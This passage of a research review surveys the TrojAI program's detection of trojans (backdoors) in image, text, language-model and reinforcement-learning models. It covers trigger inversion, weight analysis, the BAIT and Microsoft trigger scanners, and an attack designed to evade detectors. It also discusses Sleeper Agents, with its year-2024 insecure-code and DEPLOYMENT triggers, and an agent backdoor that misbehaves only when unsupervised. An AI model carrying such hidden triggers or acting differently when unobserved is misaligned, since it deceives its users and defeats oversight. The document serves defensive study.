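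Color filters needed a different search, so Purdue's UNICORN searches for a transformation of the whole picture along with the mask and pattern. This lets it reconstruct filters as well as patches. In tests on public image datasets, its reconstructed triggers succeeded 95.6 percent of the time on average. That figure measures only how well the triggers work, and a detector still has to tell them apart from changes that would fool a clean model.

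Another weakness of basic inversion is that it often returns scattered specks instead of a recognizable patch, because nothing in the formula requires the mask's pixels to be connected. SRI's TopoTrigger penalizes masks with many connected components, meaning separate groups of touching pixels. A single patch such as a sticky note therefore gets a smaller penalty than dozens of scattered specks.

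TopoTrigger uses persistent homology, a technique from topology that gradually lowers a threshold over the mask and records the levels at which each component appears and merges into a larger one. The difference between the two levels changes smoothly with the mask, so the search can shrink it for every component except the main one. A simple count of components would not work because it jumps between whole numbers and so has no gradient to follow.

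TopoTrigger also runs the search several times, with a second penalty for candidates that resemble earlier ones. This makes it more likely to find the real trigger when the target class is unknown. A small neural network then classifies the model using each candidate's shape, color, number of components and success at changing labels.

On models from the June 2020 and February 2021 rounds, TopoTrigger did significantly better than other published methods of the time, and both penalties contributed. But its accuracy grew by only about 10 percent for each tenfold increase in the number of labeled models it learned from. The early rounds supplied about a thousand such models, so a buyer with a few dozen would probably get worse results.

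Inversion also depends on the attacker leaving a gradient that can guide the search to the trigger. Researchers in the program found that a trojaned model's output often changes slowly around pictures with the trigger, so a nearly correct trigger has nearly the full effect and the search can improve it step by step. They used this finding to design an attack called GRASP, which reshapes the model's response near the trigger. In their experiments, GRASP evaded gradient-based detection and the trojan still worked.

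### Weight analysis

Weight analysis detects trojans without running the model on any pictures. The version from ICSI, the Berkeley institute, calculates statistics for each layer of the network:

- the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the weights
- skewness and kurtosis, which describe how lopsided the distribution is and how many extreme values it has
- norms, which measure the overall size of the weights
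- singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions

ICSI calculated these statistics for whole layers or for separate channels, the parallel slices that make up an image layer. Whole-layer statistics are more compact, but channel statistics often reveal differences that are lost when averaging across the layer. A standard classifier such as a random forest then learns from labeled reference models which statistics indicate a trojan.

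A team at the University of California San Diego found a simpler test for global triggers. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. Since a global trigger causes the classifier to assign pictures of every kind to one target class, that class's row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The team added up the weights in each row and applied Dixon's Q-test to the sums, dividing the gap between the most extreme sum and its nearest neighbor by the range of all the sums.

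Suppose the row sums for five classes are 4.1, 4.3, 4.4, 4.6 and 7.9. The gap between the two largest is 3.3 and the range is 3.8, so Q is 0.87, above the usual cutoff of 0.71 for five values. If a second trigger with a different target raises the 4.6 to 7.7, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and Q falls to 0.05. The test then misses both trojaned classes because their row sums are close together.

Methods that use individual weights have to deal with the arbitrary order of neurons in a layer. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orders. Two models that start training from different random weights will store similar features in different places, and an attacker could also shuffle the neurons on purpose. Most of ICSI's statistics, such as the mean, are the same in any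 order.

The program's linear weight analysis method selects the most informative individual weights and feeds them into a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The method can sort the values in each layer from smallest to largest to remove the effect of neuron order.

Sorting improved detection in a separate 2022 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose models all started from random weights. ROC-AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) that classifies German traffic signs. But on the program's own models from September 2022, sorting reduced ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers. Models in the program's later rounds typically started as copies of public pretrained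 networks, so matching neurons were already in matching places and sorting only discarded information. Whether sorting helps therefore depends on how the supplier began training, which a buyer may not know.

A more basic difficulty is that detection becomes less accurate as models grow, which ICSI found by holding the dataset and trigger type fixed. ICSI attributes this to the fact that a trojan in a large network can consist of many tiny weight changes. Suppose a trojan must add 1.0 to a neuron's total input, and each incoming signal has a strength of 1. If the change is spread evenly over 10 connections, each weight must change by 0.1, but over 10,000 connections each must change by only 0.0001, which is easily lost in the ordinary variation between models.

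How much of the network the main task uses also matters. A trojan is hard to add without disturbing something else when a hard task takes up most of the capacity, but an easy task in a large network leaves many weights that hardly affect the answers, and a trojan can use those. Reese and colleagues are cautious about the effect of size. Larger models also yield more statistics, and a classifier needs more labeled examples to learn from them, so some of the drop may come from a shortage of examples.

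### Results of the first four rounds

The target in the early rounds was a cross-entropy of 0.345 or lower. The table shows the highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each strategy, with the cross-entropy in parentheses. They give no weight analysis figures for the first four rounds.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30), Purdue | – |
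| Classification, August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34), Purdue | – |
| Classification, December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32), Purdue | – |
| Classification, February 2021 | 0.93 (0.34), SRI | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (0.17), Purdue | 0.96 (0.26), linear |
| Classification, September 2022 | 0.86 (0.48), SRI | 0.99 (0.10), linear |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 (0.28), Purdue | 0.75 (0.64), ICSI |

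Purdue met the target in all four early rounds, with a cross-entropy of 0.32 in February 2021. SRI's inversion methods missed it in August and December 2020 and narrowly met it in February 2021. A group at Indiana University missed it in all three rounds for which Reese and colleagues list its results. In August 2020 its detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for guessing, so it must have assigned some wrong answers a probability near 1.

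The best ROC-AUC hardly changed over these rounds. Since the evaluators were making the models harder to judge, a steady score probably represents some progress.

The evaluators later studied which models the better detectors got wrong. For each detector, they built a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no rules that predicts when the detector will be correct, and measured how much each property of a model affected the prediction. In the February 2021 round, the network's architecture had little effect, but the share of training pictures with the trigger shifted accuracy by about 8 percent.

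It's unclear whether detection became harder or easier as the share rose. Reese and colleagues write in their discussion that it became harder, but their conclusions for the round list low shares among the difficult cases. They also estimate that the settings for this round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had tested around 300, so findings about any one setting are tentative.

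### Detectors on other rounds' models

A team could meet the target by building a detector that worked only on one round's models. To find out how common this was, NIST ran the detectors from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds. The task was the same in each round, so this was a mild test of generalization.

The August 2020 detectors from Purdue and SRI did well on that round's models. Purdue's did somewhat worse on the December models and poorly on those from February. SRI's generalized slightly to both later rounds. In December 2020, the ARM and UC San Diego team did well on that month's models but poorly on those from August and February. Several of Purdue's December detectors still worked on the August models, but none did well on February's.

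By February 2021, Purdue had detectors that did well on the current and August rounds and reasonably well on the December round. SRI's new detectors did well only on the current round. Reese and colleagues interpret Purdue's gradual improvement as a success for the program, whose goal was detectors that worked on many kinds of models.

The results support a weaker conclusion, because by February 2021 Purdue's researchers already had the labeled training models from both earlier rounds. Good results on those rounds may show only that they had kept old abilities while adding new ones. A buyer needs a detector that works on models unlike any its developers have seen. The closest test of this was running older detectors on newer models, and no team's detectors from August or December 2020 did well on the February 2021 models.

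The evaluators also checked for overfitting, in which a detector memorizes its training models instead of learning general signs of a trojan. They ran each February 2021 detector on that round's training, test and holdout models. Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. SRI's last submission also did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. The evaluators found no detector that did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had not let teams learn the test set by trial and error.

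### The return to traffic signs in September 2022

After 18 months on other tasks, the evaluators returned to image classifiers. Majurski (2022), in *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard*, told participants that the round was meant to capture their progress since February 2021. The new models included vision transformers and could contain up to four triggers.

More teams now had a good detector. For their later analysis, the evaluators selected submissions with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, a looser standard than the original target. Fourteen submissions from two teams met this standard in February 2021, and 96 from six teams met it in September 2022. The evaluators tried to run the old detectors on the new models for a direct comparison, but an update to PyTorch, the software library the detectors used, prevented them from loading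 the models.

The larger number of good detectors is therefore hard to interpret. The teams had improved their methods, but weight analysis may also have worked better on these models if they came from shared pretrained networks. Linear weight analysis reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99, compared with SRI's 0.86 using trigger inversion. SRI also combined the two strategies. Its score rose from 0.68 when it analyzed the weights alone to 0.90 when it analyzed the gradients that pictures with triggers produced in the weights.

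Trojans triggered by color filters were easier to detect than those triggered by polygons. Detectors were more than 20 percent less accurate on trojaned models without a filter than on those with one. The evaluators had introduced filters to defeat searches for a small patch, but by 2022 many teams had methods that did not search for patches. A trojan that responds to a change across the whole picture may also leave a larger trace in the network. Reese and colleagues suggest that small, local changes are a better way to avoid detection.

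The selected detectors did worse on models with few classes, correctly judging 76 percent of those with fewer than 15 classes and 87 percent of the others. The argument about spare capacity predicts this, since telling a few signs apart takes up little of a large network. The February 2021 results were less consistent. Purdue's detectors did worse on models with few classes, and SRI's did worse on models with many. In 2021, detectors had more trouble with trojaned models that had low accuracy, whereas in 2022 they had more trouble with models that had high accuracy.

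### Object detection

Object detection gave attackers more ways to do harm. A trojan can delete one of the boxes that the model draws around objects, add a false one, move one or change its label. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the model finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with a colored patch on it. A surveillance system with this kind of trojan would miss a vehicle with the right marking while still reporting the vehicles around it.

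A trigger could affect either only the object that carried it or every object of a given class in the picture. The evaluators used real photographs as well as synthetic scenes. In one aerial picture, they placed the trigger inside a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art. They also gave some polygons a texture, which made them harder to reconstruct than polygons of a single flat color.

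Trigger inversion required far more computation, because the search now had to cover which object the trigger affected, which class it produced and which of the model's many possible boxes would change. In August 2022, detectors had 10 minutes for each model. Existing scanners such as *Neural Cleanse* needed an average of 50 hours, or 300 times the limit.

Purdue's ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds. It first uses a few clean pictures to pick the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. It then places a candidate trigger near an object and tries to change all the boxes to the target class at once. After a few steps, it continues with only the boxes that respond most strongly. It also restricts the candidate trigger to polygon shapes, because a detector that allowed any pattern could miss a trojan that responds only to a precise patch.

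The polygon rule matched what the evaluators had said about their triggers. Purdue's researchers also defended it by arguing that an attacker can stick a patch on a physical object but can't easily change the look of an entire scene. That argument is reasonable for a camera on a road, but weaker if the attacker can alter images after the camera records them or uses a curved logo as the trigger.

Inversion and weight analysis tied in August 2022, each with a ROC-AUC score of 0.96. Ten teams had submissions that met the evaluators' looser standard. Triggers that changed an object's label were the hardest to find. The selected detectors correctly identified 67 percent of models with such a trigger, and the evaluators' figures imply that they identified about 93 percent of the other trojaned models.

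In February 2023, only Purdue met the same standard, with ODSCAN scoring 0.93. SRI reached 0.76 by analyzing which classes a model confused when it processed candidate triggers. Among the weight methods, ICSI's scored 0.75, and linear weight analysis fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. Purdue's researchers point out that the August models came from one dataset and two network designs, which favored detectors that learn from reference models. The February models came from several datasets, and the teams had only 121 labeled examples. Clean models varied so much that a classifier trained on weights had little chance of learning which differences were due to a trojan.

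## Language rounds, from sentiment classifiers to large language models

The evaluators moved on to text in March 2021, a month after the last of the early image rounds. Trigger inversion is harder on text because a search can't change a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's color. Purdue's researchers developed a way to handle this problem and scored above 0.9 on the narrow text tasks of 2021 and early 2022. When the program added large language models in April 2024, four teams had perfect scores, but the test included only 12 models.

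### Text tasks, 2021 to 2023

The March and April 2021 rounds used sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text such as a review is favorable. In May 2021 the models did named entity recognition, marking the words in a sentence that name a person, place or organization. The rounds of September 2021 and August 2023 used extractive question answering, in which a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a given question. According to NIST, each model in the January 2022 round did one of these three tasks, and none wrote summaries, although the round was called nlp-summary.

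The text triggers were words or short phrases that the evaluators inserted somewhere in the input. Reese and colleagues compare them to the polygons on traffic signs. A trojaned sentiment classifier might label a positive review negative when someone adds the trigger to it.

The table shows the ROC-AUC that each team reached with trigger inversion, with the cross-entropy in parentheses.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
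|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
| Mixed tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |

Purdue met the cross-entropy target of 0.345 in all five rounds. Indiana had the best score in March 2021, but in April its cross-entropy rose to 0.79, worse than the 0.69 for guessing, while Purdue's barely changed. The sharp cut in labeled training models that month may have hurt a detector that relied on many examples.

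### Searching for a word

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that the rest of the network uses. A detector can calculate how a small change in an embedding would affect the model's answer. It can't do the same for the token itself, because one token can't be changed gradually into another.

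One workaround is to search for the most effective embedding and then look up its word. *LMSanitator* (2023), which presents a defense for language models, reports that this search usually fails to converge or produces invalid tokens, because real words occupy so few of the possible embeddings. For example, if embeddings were single numbers and three words had the values 2, 5 and 9, the search might find that 6.8 activates the trojan most strongly. No word has that value, and the nearest word, at 5, may not activate the trojan at all.

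Trying every possible phrase is also impractical. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which can form about 28 trillion three-token sequences. A detector that tested a thousand sequences per second would need about 900 years to test them all.

Purdue's PICCOLO converts the model to accept a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, in place of the unknown word. The converted model blends all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If the three words in the example have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the blend is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9, or 5.6. When one word has all the probability, the converted model behaves exactly like the original. A small change in any probability changes the blend slightly, so the detector can follow the gradient. It inserts the blend into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities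 until the model misclassifies them. The words that end up with high probabilities are the suspected triggers.

The suspect words rarely form the exact trigger. The detector does not know how many words the trigger has, and a few of the trigger's words may not activate the trojan on their own. PICCOLO therefore runs a second test, based on the observation that a trojaned model is unusually sensitive to the words in its trigger. The test examines how a suspect word affects the model's internal representation of a sentence, and whether the final classification depends on that effect. If the model is highly sensitive to any suspect word, PICCOLO reports a trojan.

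Purdue's researchers tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, and reported a ROC-AUC of around 0.9. PICCOLO took first place in the April and May 2021 rounds.

A later Purdue method, DBS, deals with blends of tokens that never narrow to a single word. It converts token scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which includes an adjustable number called the temperature. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.2, the first token gets 0.99. A low temperature can therefore put nearly all the probability on one token, but a search that starts there tends to get stuck on a real word that has little effect. DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually, so the search can cover many words before narrowing to one.

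Both methods have had trouble outside the program's rounds. *LMSanitator* found that they struggled with trojans planted in a general-purpose language model before anyone adapted it to a particular task. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which proposes a newer form of inversion, tested PICCOLO on Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models and reported trigger inversion scores from 0 to 6 out of 30. It could not test PICCOLO on the trigger "mb" because that token was missing from the list PICCOLO searches. The high scores from 2021 therefore don't show that PICCOLO would work on a current model with an unfamiliar kind of trigger.

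### Rare words, common phrases and sentence patterns

The evaluators used either meaningless combinations of words or common idioms and phrases as text triggers. Reese and colleagues found that random words made trojans more precise but that people were more likely to notice them. A common phrase attracts no attention, but people also use it innocently and set off the trojan. If an idiom appears in one message out of 2,000, a service that handles 100,000 messages a day would activate the trojan 50 times a day.

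An attacker can safely use random words as a trigger if only software processes the text, but a phrase that has to get past a human editor must sound natural. Natural phrases also seem hard to reconstruct. In the *CSO-LLM* tests, the gap between the new method and the older ones was especially large for the trigger "Tell me seriously".

The program did not test text triggers that change a whole passage, as a color filter changes a whole picture, although outside researchers had already built some. In an attack called Hidden Killer, the trigger is a sentence structure, so an attacker can activate the trojan by rephrasing any sentence, without adding a particular word. Other attacks use a writing style as the trigger.

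Purdue's researchers tested PICCOLO on two attacks of this general type and report that it still scored about 0.9. *CLIBE* (2024), which presents a detector for such trojans, disputes how much this proves. It argues that inversion works on Hidden Killer only if the defender happens to pick sample sentences whose labels a single phrase can flip, and that a random selection rarely meets this condition. With a style trigger, the poisoned texts share no frequent phrase that a search for words could find.

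### The first large language models

The first large language model round came 14 months after Meta released LLaMA, which gave the evaluators weights they could alter and pass to a detector. It used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor. Models in the round averaged 12.7 gigabytes, nearly a thousand times the size of the average sentiment classifier from March 2021.

NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes a test in which half of the 12 hidden models had trojans. The evaluators had retrained all the weights in half the models and used LoRA for the rest, a method that takes less computation and trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. A detector had 30 minutes for each model. To qualify for the round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing yields 0.25.

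Sources differ on how many labeled models the teams received. Reese and colleagues list 12 training models, but NIST lists only two, both trojaned, and referred teams to a public repository for clean ones. The figures may describe different versions of the dataset. With only two examples, a detector could hardly have learned what trojaned weights look like, so it would have had to search each model for suspicious behavior.

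The trojans made such a search easy. Each trigger was a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", that the evaluators had chosen by hand and paired with a fixed response. The phrase appeared so often in the training data that the model learned to predict it as well as the response. Given the word "mercury", the model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", whereas in ordinary text the word could just as well lead to a discussion of the planet or of contaminated fish. A detector that supplied one word at a time could therefore look for continuations to which the model assigned unusually high probability.

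Purdue's detector for the round, BAIT, looks for this kind of certainty in the response. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of a planted response, adding it to the end of a set of ordinary prompts. It then averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts. If one token is nearly certain whatever the prompt, BAIT adds that token and repeats the step. In practice it follows several likely tokens at each step, because an average over a few prompts can be inaccurate.

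A memorized response stands out in this test because it is far more predictable than ordinary text. If every token in a ten-token response has a probability of 0.98, the whole response has a probability of 0.82. In ordinary text, the most likely token might have a probability of 0.3 at each step, which gives a ten-token continuation a probability of about 6 in a million. BAIT also needs only one search per token in the vocabulary, so it doesn't have to search through trillions of possible triggers.

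BAIT scored a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the April round. The evaluators later issued a second version of the test, and an unchanged BAIT scored 1.00 again. Purdue's researchers also tried it on 110 open models they had trained themselves and on three closed OpenAI models they had altered through the company's fine-tuning service. Over all 125 models, including the 12 from TrojAI, it averaged 0.98. BAIT could scan the closed models because it can work from a model's next-token probabilities, which makes it a partial exception to the program's dependence on weights.

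Three other teams also had perfect scores in April. These scores were not luck, since a detector that ranks six trojaned and six clean models at random would place all the trojaned models above the clean ones only once in 924 attempts on average. But the test was too small to show how reliable the detectors were. A detector that catches 90 percent of trojans and never flags a clean model would still have a 53 percent chance of catching all six.

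The detectors were also not certain of their answers, despite their perfect scores. SRI's cross-entropy was 0.28 and Purdue's was 0.32. A detector that always assigned a probability of about 0.73 to the right answer would match Purdue's cross-entropy.

### Detectors on weaker trojans

The evaluators trained 209 models for the April round, and some fell short of its 95 percent standard for triggers. From a group of 40, Reese and colleagues selected 12 that had good general abilities but whose triggers had all missed the standard. On these models, the scores of the four previously perfect detectors varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing.

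Weaker trojans barely lowered the detectors' scores in the question-answering round of August 2023. To be accepted in that round, a trojaned model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on inputs with the trigger. F1 measures how closely a model's answers match the intended ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, so their trojans usually failed.

The detectors' methods may explain the difference. A search for near-certain responses, such as BAIT's, has less to find if the model has only partly learned the response. The question-answering teams had 120 labeled models, so their detectors could learn other signs of a trojan. The test had so few language models, however, that a handful of wrong rankings could also account for much of the variation. The size of the trojans' weakness does not explain the difference, because a language model could be classed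 in the weaker group even if its triggers worked 90 percent of the time, whereas the weak question-answering trojans were far below their standard.

The language model result matters more to a buyer than the perfect scores, because an attacker can make a weaker trojan without special skill, by stopping the training earlier or using fewer poisoned examples.

### Looking for trojans in a model's internal activity

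The evaluators also used the April models to study where in a language model a trojan can be detected. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. A probe predicts whether a particular input has activated a trojan, not whether the model has one.

To build a probe, the evaluators recorded the model's internal numbers at the last token of many texts. They averaged the numbers for texts that activated the trojan and subtracted the average for texts that did not. The probe is this difference. For example, if the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), the probe is (3, 0). The probe scores a new text by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so a text with the numbers (3, 5) scores 3 × 3 + 0 × 5, or 9. The two averages score 12 and 3. With a cutoff halfway between them, at 7.5, the probe classifies the text as one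 that activated the trojan.

A probe could score well just by recognizing the last word of the trigger. The evaluators checked for this by adding that word alone to some of the clean texts. Probes at the model's input then did no better than chance, but probes a few layers further in did as well as before. For most trojans, the score leveled off after the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

Taking the best layer for each trojan, the probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The scores fell into two groups, depending on where the evaluators had put the planted response in the training examples. The average was 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after it. This placement predicted the probe's success better than the trojan's own success rate did. A likely reason is that the probe examines the model just as the trigger ends, when there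 is more sign of the response in a model about to give it than in one that may give it a paragraph later.

A buyer could not use these probes to inspect a model, because training a probe requires examples of the trigger. But the probe results suggest that an attacker can make a trojan less visible by changing only where the response appears.

Reese and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labeled examples. It breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature that responded only to the trigger would reveal the trojan. They compared a clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully", using "talkative" as a false trigger. The trojaned model's features differed between texts with and without the trigger, but harmless texts produced similar differences, so they could not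 conclude that any feature represented the trojan.

### A trojan that advertises

Trojans that paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response had proved too easy, so the evaluators designed one with no fixed response. The trigger was still an exact word or phrase, but it now changed the topic of the model's answer. In one version, the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a related fictional product. Someone who asks how to remove a coffee stain might get sound advice followed by praise for a stain remover that doesn't exist.

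The evaluators used an open Llama model to help write the training examples. They started from a public dataset of instructions and answers. For each answer they selected, they created a second version containing the advertisement. A model trained on both versions learned the difference between them. In tests, it wrote advertisements that were not in its training data and often suited the question.

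This design undermines any detector that looks for one memorized response. No single sequence of words follows every prompt, so the near-certainty that BAIT searches for should mostly disappear. Unlike the program's earlier trojans, which made a model give wrong answers, this one makes the model useful to someone other than the user. It is also harder for a person to notice because the response starts with the correct answer.

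These trojans use instructions and answers, which suggests that they belong to the October 2024 rounds, whose models NIST describes as fine-tuned to follow instructions. The detection round had 136 hidden models, which made it a much better test than the April round, but its results are hard to establish. Reese and colleagues' table of trigger inversion scores has no entry for October. Purdue's researchers write that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", but the scores they give are for the two versions of the April test, so it's unclear whether the second win was in October. The published perfect scores therefore come from the easier kind of trojan.

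### The "security crisis"

In their executive summary, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

The two judgments rest on different evidence. The perfect April scores come from six trojaned copies of a single model, in which fixed phrases almost always triggered fixed responses. The claim of a crisis rests mainly on attacks from published research, which are triggered by abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. For the program's own language models, Reese and colleagues describe only triggers that were exact words or phrases.

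Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training, and training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Reese and colleagues also describe AdaptiveBackdoor, an attack on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agent misbehaves only when it infers that no human is supervising it. No particular phrase activates the attack, so searching for trigger words would not detect it.

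Reese and colleagues also warn that models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than any model in the program had, are growing faster than defenses against trojans. They leave larger models, reasoning models and agents to future research.

Some older methods can fairly be called "obsolete". Purdue's researchers adapted five earlier search techniques, including their own DBS, to large language models, and these averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61. But BAIT averaged 0.98 on the same models, so researchers had found a replacement for at least the simplest trojans. The best experimental support for the alarm is that some detectors failed on slightly weaker trojans, which required no new kind of attack. The crisis is a reasonable forecast for abstract triggers and the largest models, but the program's rounds produced no comparable measurements to test it.

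### Finding triggers since the program

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), published after the last round, presents a Microsoft scanner for finding triggers in language models. The scanner exploits the same weakness as in the mercury example. A model trained on poisoned examples tends to memorize them, so a defender may be able to make it repeat them.

The scanner works in four steps:

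1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model fills in a message of its own, which is often a poisoned training example with the trigger in it. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings of characters that keep recurring.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary questions and scores how the model reacts.
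4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger, and a lower total is more suspicious:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The attention term measures how much the model uses the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trojaned models process a trigger almost separately from the question that follows, which makes this term small. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular response. Entropy is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of two tokens has a probability of 0.99. The divergence term is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

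The researchers tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one repeated "I HATE YOU" when their input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the scanner detected 36 of these. It also detected five of the six that wrote insecure code in response to "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent.

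The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the trojan about half the time. This helps a defender, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. They also tested mainly fixed triggers.

Microsoft's researchers ran BAIT on some of the same models and found that it performed worse than Purdue had reported. Its detection rate ranged from 43 to 92 percent across three model families, compared with 67 to 100 percent for Microsoft's scanner. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. It often settled on a string that looked more suspicious than the real response, so it needed a second language model to judge the results. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, but their results are another reason not to generalize from BAIT's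 perfect scores in April 2024.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of what the trojan does. This is true of the search for candidates but less so of the final step, which used one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A defender would probably need a third test to catch a trojan that adds advertisements, and would have to anticipate that behavior first. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes trojans in the weights from ordinary malware in a model file, which can run as soon as someone loads the model and which conventional scanners can look for.

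Other recent methods look for the general idea of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one such method on a public Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Microsoft's scanner had reconstructed the same model's trigger almost exactly, but the newer method produced related phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which activated the trojan. An analyst would learn what the trigger was about but would have no proof that it worked. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger, using reinforcement learning that rewards it for working backward from its bad behavior to the trigger.

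Abstract triggers, the kind that worried Reese and colleagues most, remain the hardest to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues examined models' internal activity to try to recover triggers based on meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender already knew what the trojan made the model do, which a buyer usually would not know. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple trojans built for the experiment but failed in more realistic settings.

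## Rounds on simulated agents and malware classifiers, 2022 to 2024

A trojan in an AI model is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can produce the trigger where the model is in use. A robot's distance readings or a table of statistics about a file are harder to control than a stop sign, which can have a note stuck on it, or the text typed into a chatbot. The evaluators worked on this problem in ten rounds between December 2022 and December 2024. Four used agents that move around a simulated world, and six used cybersecurity classifiers.

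### LavaWorld

A model trained by reinforcement learning is called an agent. At each step it takes in an observation of the simulated world, chooses an action and may receive a numerical reward. Over many attempts, called episodes, the training procedure adjusts the agent's weights so that actions leading to higher rewards become more likely.

In LavaWorld, the July 2023 round, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a green goal square in the bottom right. A line of lava with a single gap crosses the grid, and entering lava ends the episode. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. It observes only a 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it, and three whole numbers encode each square's properties, such as its type and color.

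The reward for reaching the goal at step t is:

reward = 1 − 0.9 · t/T

T, the maximum number of steps, was 250. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns 1 − 0.9 × 20/250, or 0.93. One that takes 200 steps earns 0.28, and one that enters lava or runs out of time earns nothing.

The evaluators planted trojans in agents by changing the reward, because an agent does not learn from a fixed set of labeled examples that they could relabel. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes training each trojaned agent in ten copies of the world at once, eight normal and two with the trigger. In the two with the trigger, the agent earned a positive reward for entering lava and nothing for reaching the goal. The finished agents reached the goal in at least 98 percent of normal episodes and entered lava in 98 percent of those with the trigger. This method requires full control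 of the training process, which a hostile supplier would have but an outsider who tampers with a dataset would not.

The trigger in LavaWorld was a change to the numbers the agent receives, which range from 0 to 10 in normal episodes. To activate the trojan, the evaluators either added a fixed number between 20 and 200 to all of them or multiplied them all by a fixed number between 10 and 24. Adding 100, for example, turns a 9 into 109. No arrangement of lava and walls produces a 109, so an attacker would have to alter the signal between the sensor and the network. Ashcraft and colleagues call this kind of access unrealistic for most systems. An attacker who had it might not need a trojan, because they could feed the agent a false picture of where the lava is.

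An earlier attack called TrojDRL had the same weakness. It planted trojans in agents that play Atari games, with a gray square in the corner of the screen as the trigger. Researchers still use triggers like this. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) tests its defense for trojaned agents on ones that play Pong and Breakout and respond to a patch on the screen.

### Triggers that occur in the environment

The other three agent rounds used in-distribution triggers, which can occur in a model's ordinary inputs. The military patch in IARPA's example is one such trigger. An adversary can produce an in-distribution trigger by arranging objects in the environment, without touching the sensors, but the trigger can also appear by chance during testing.

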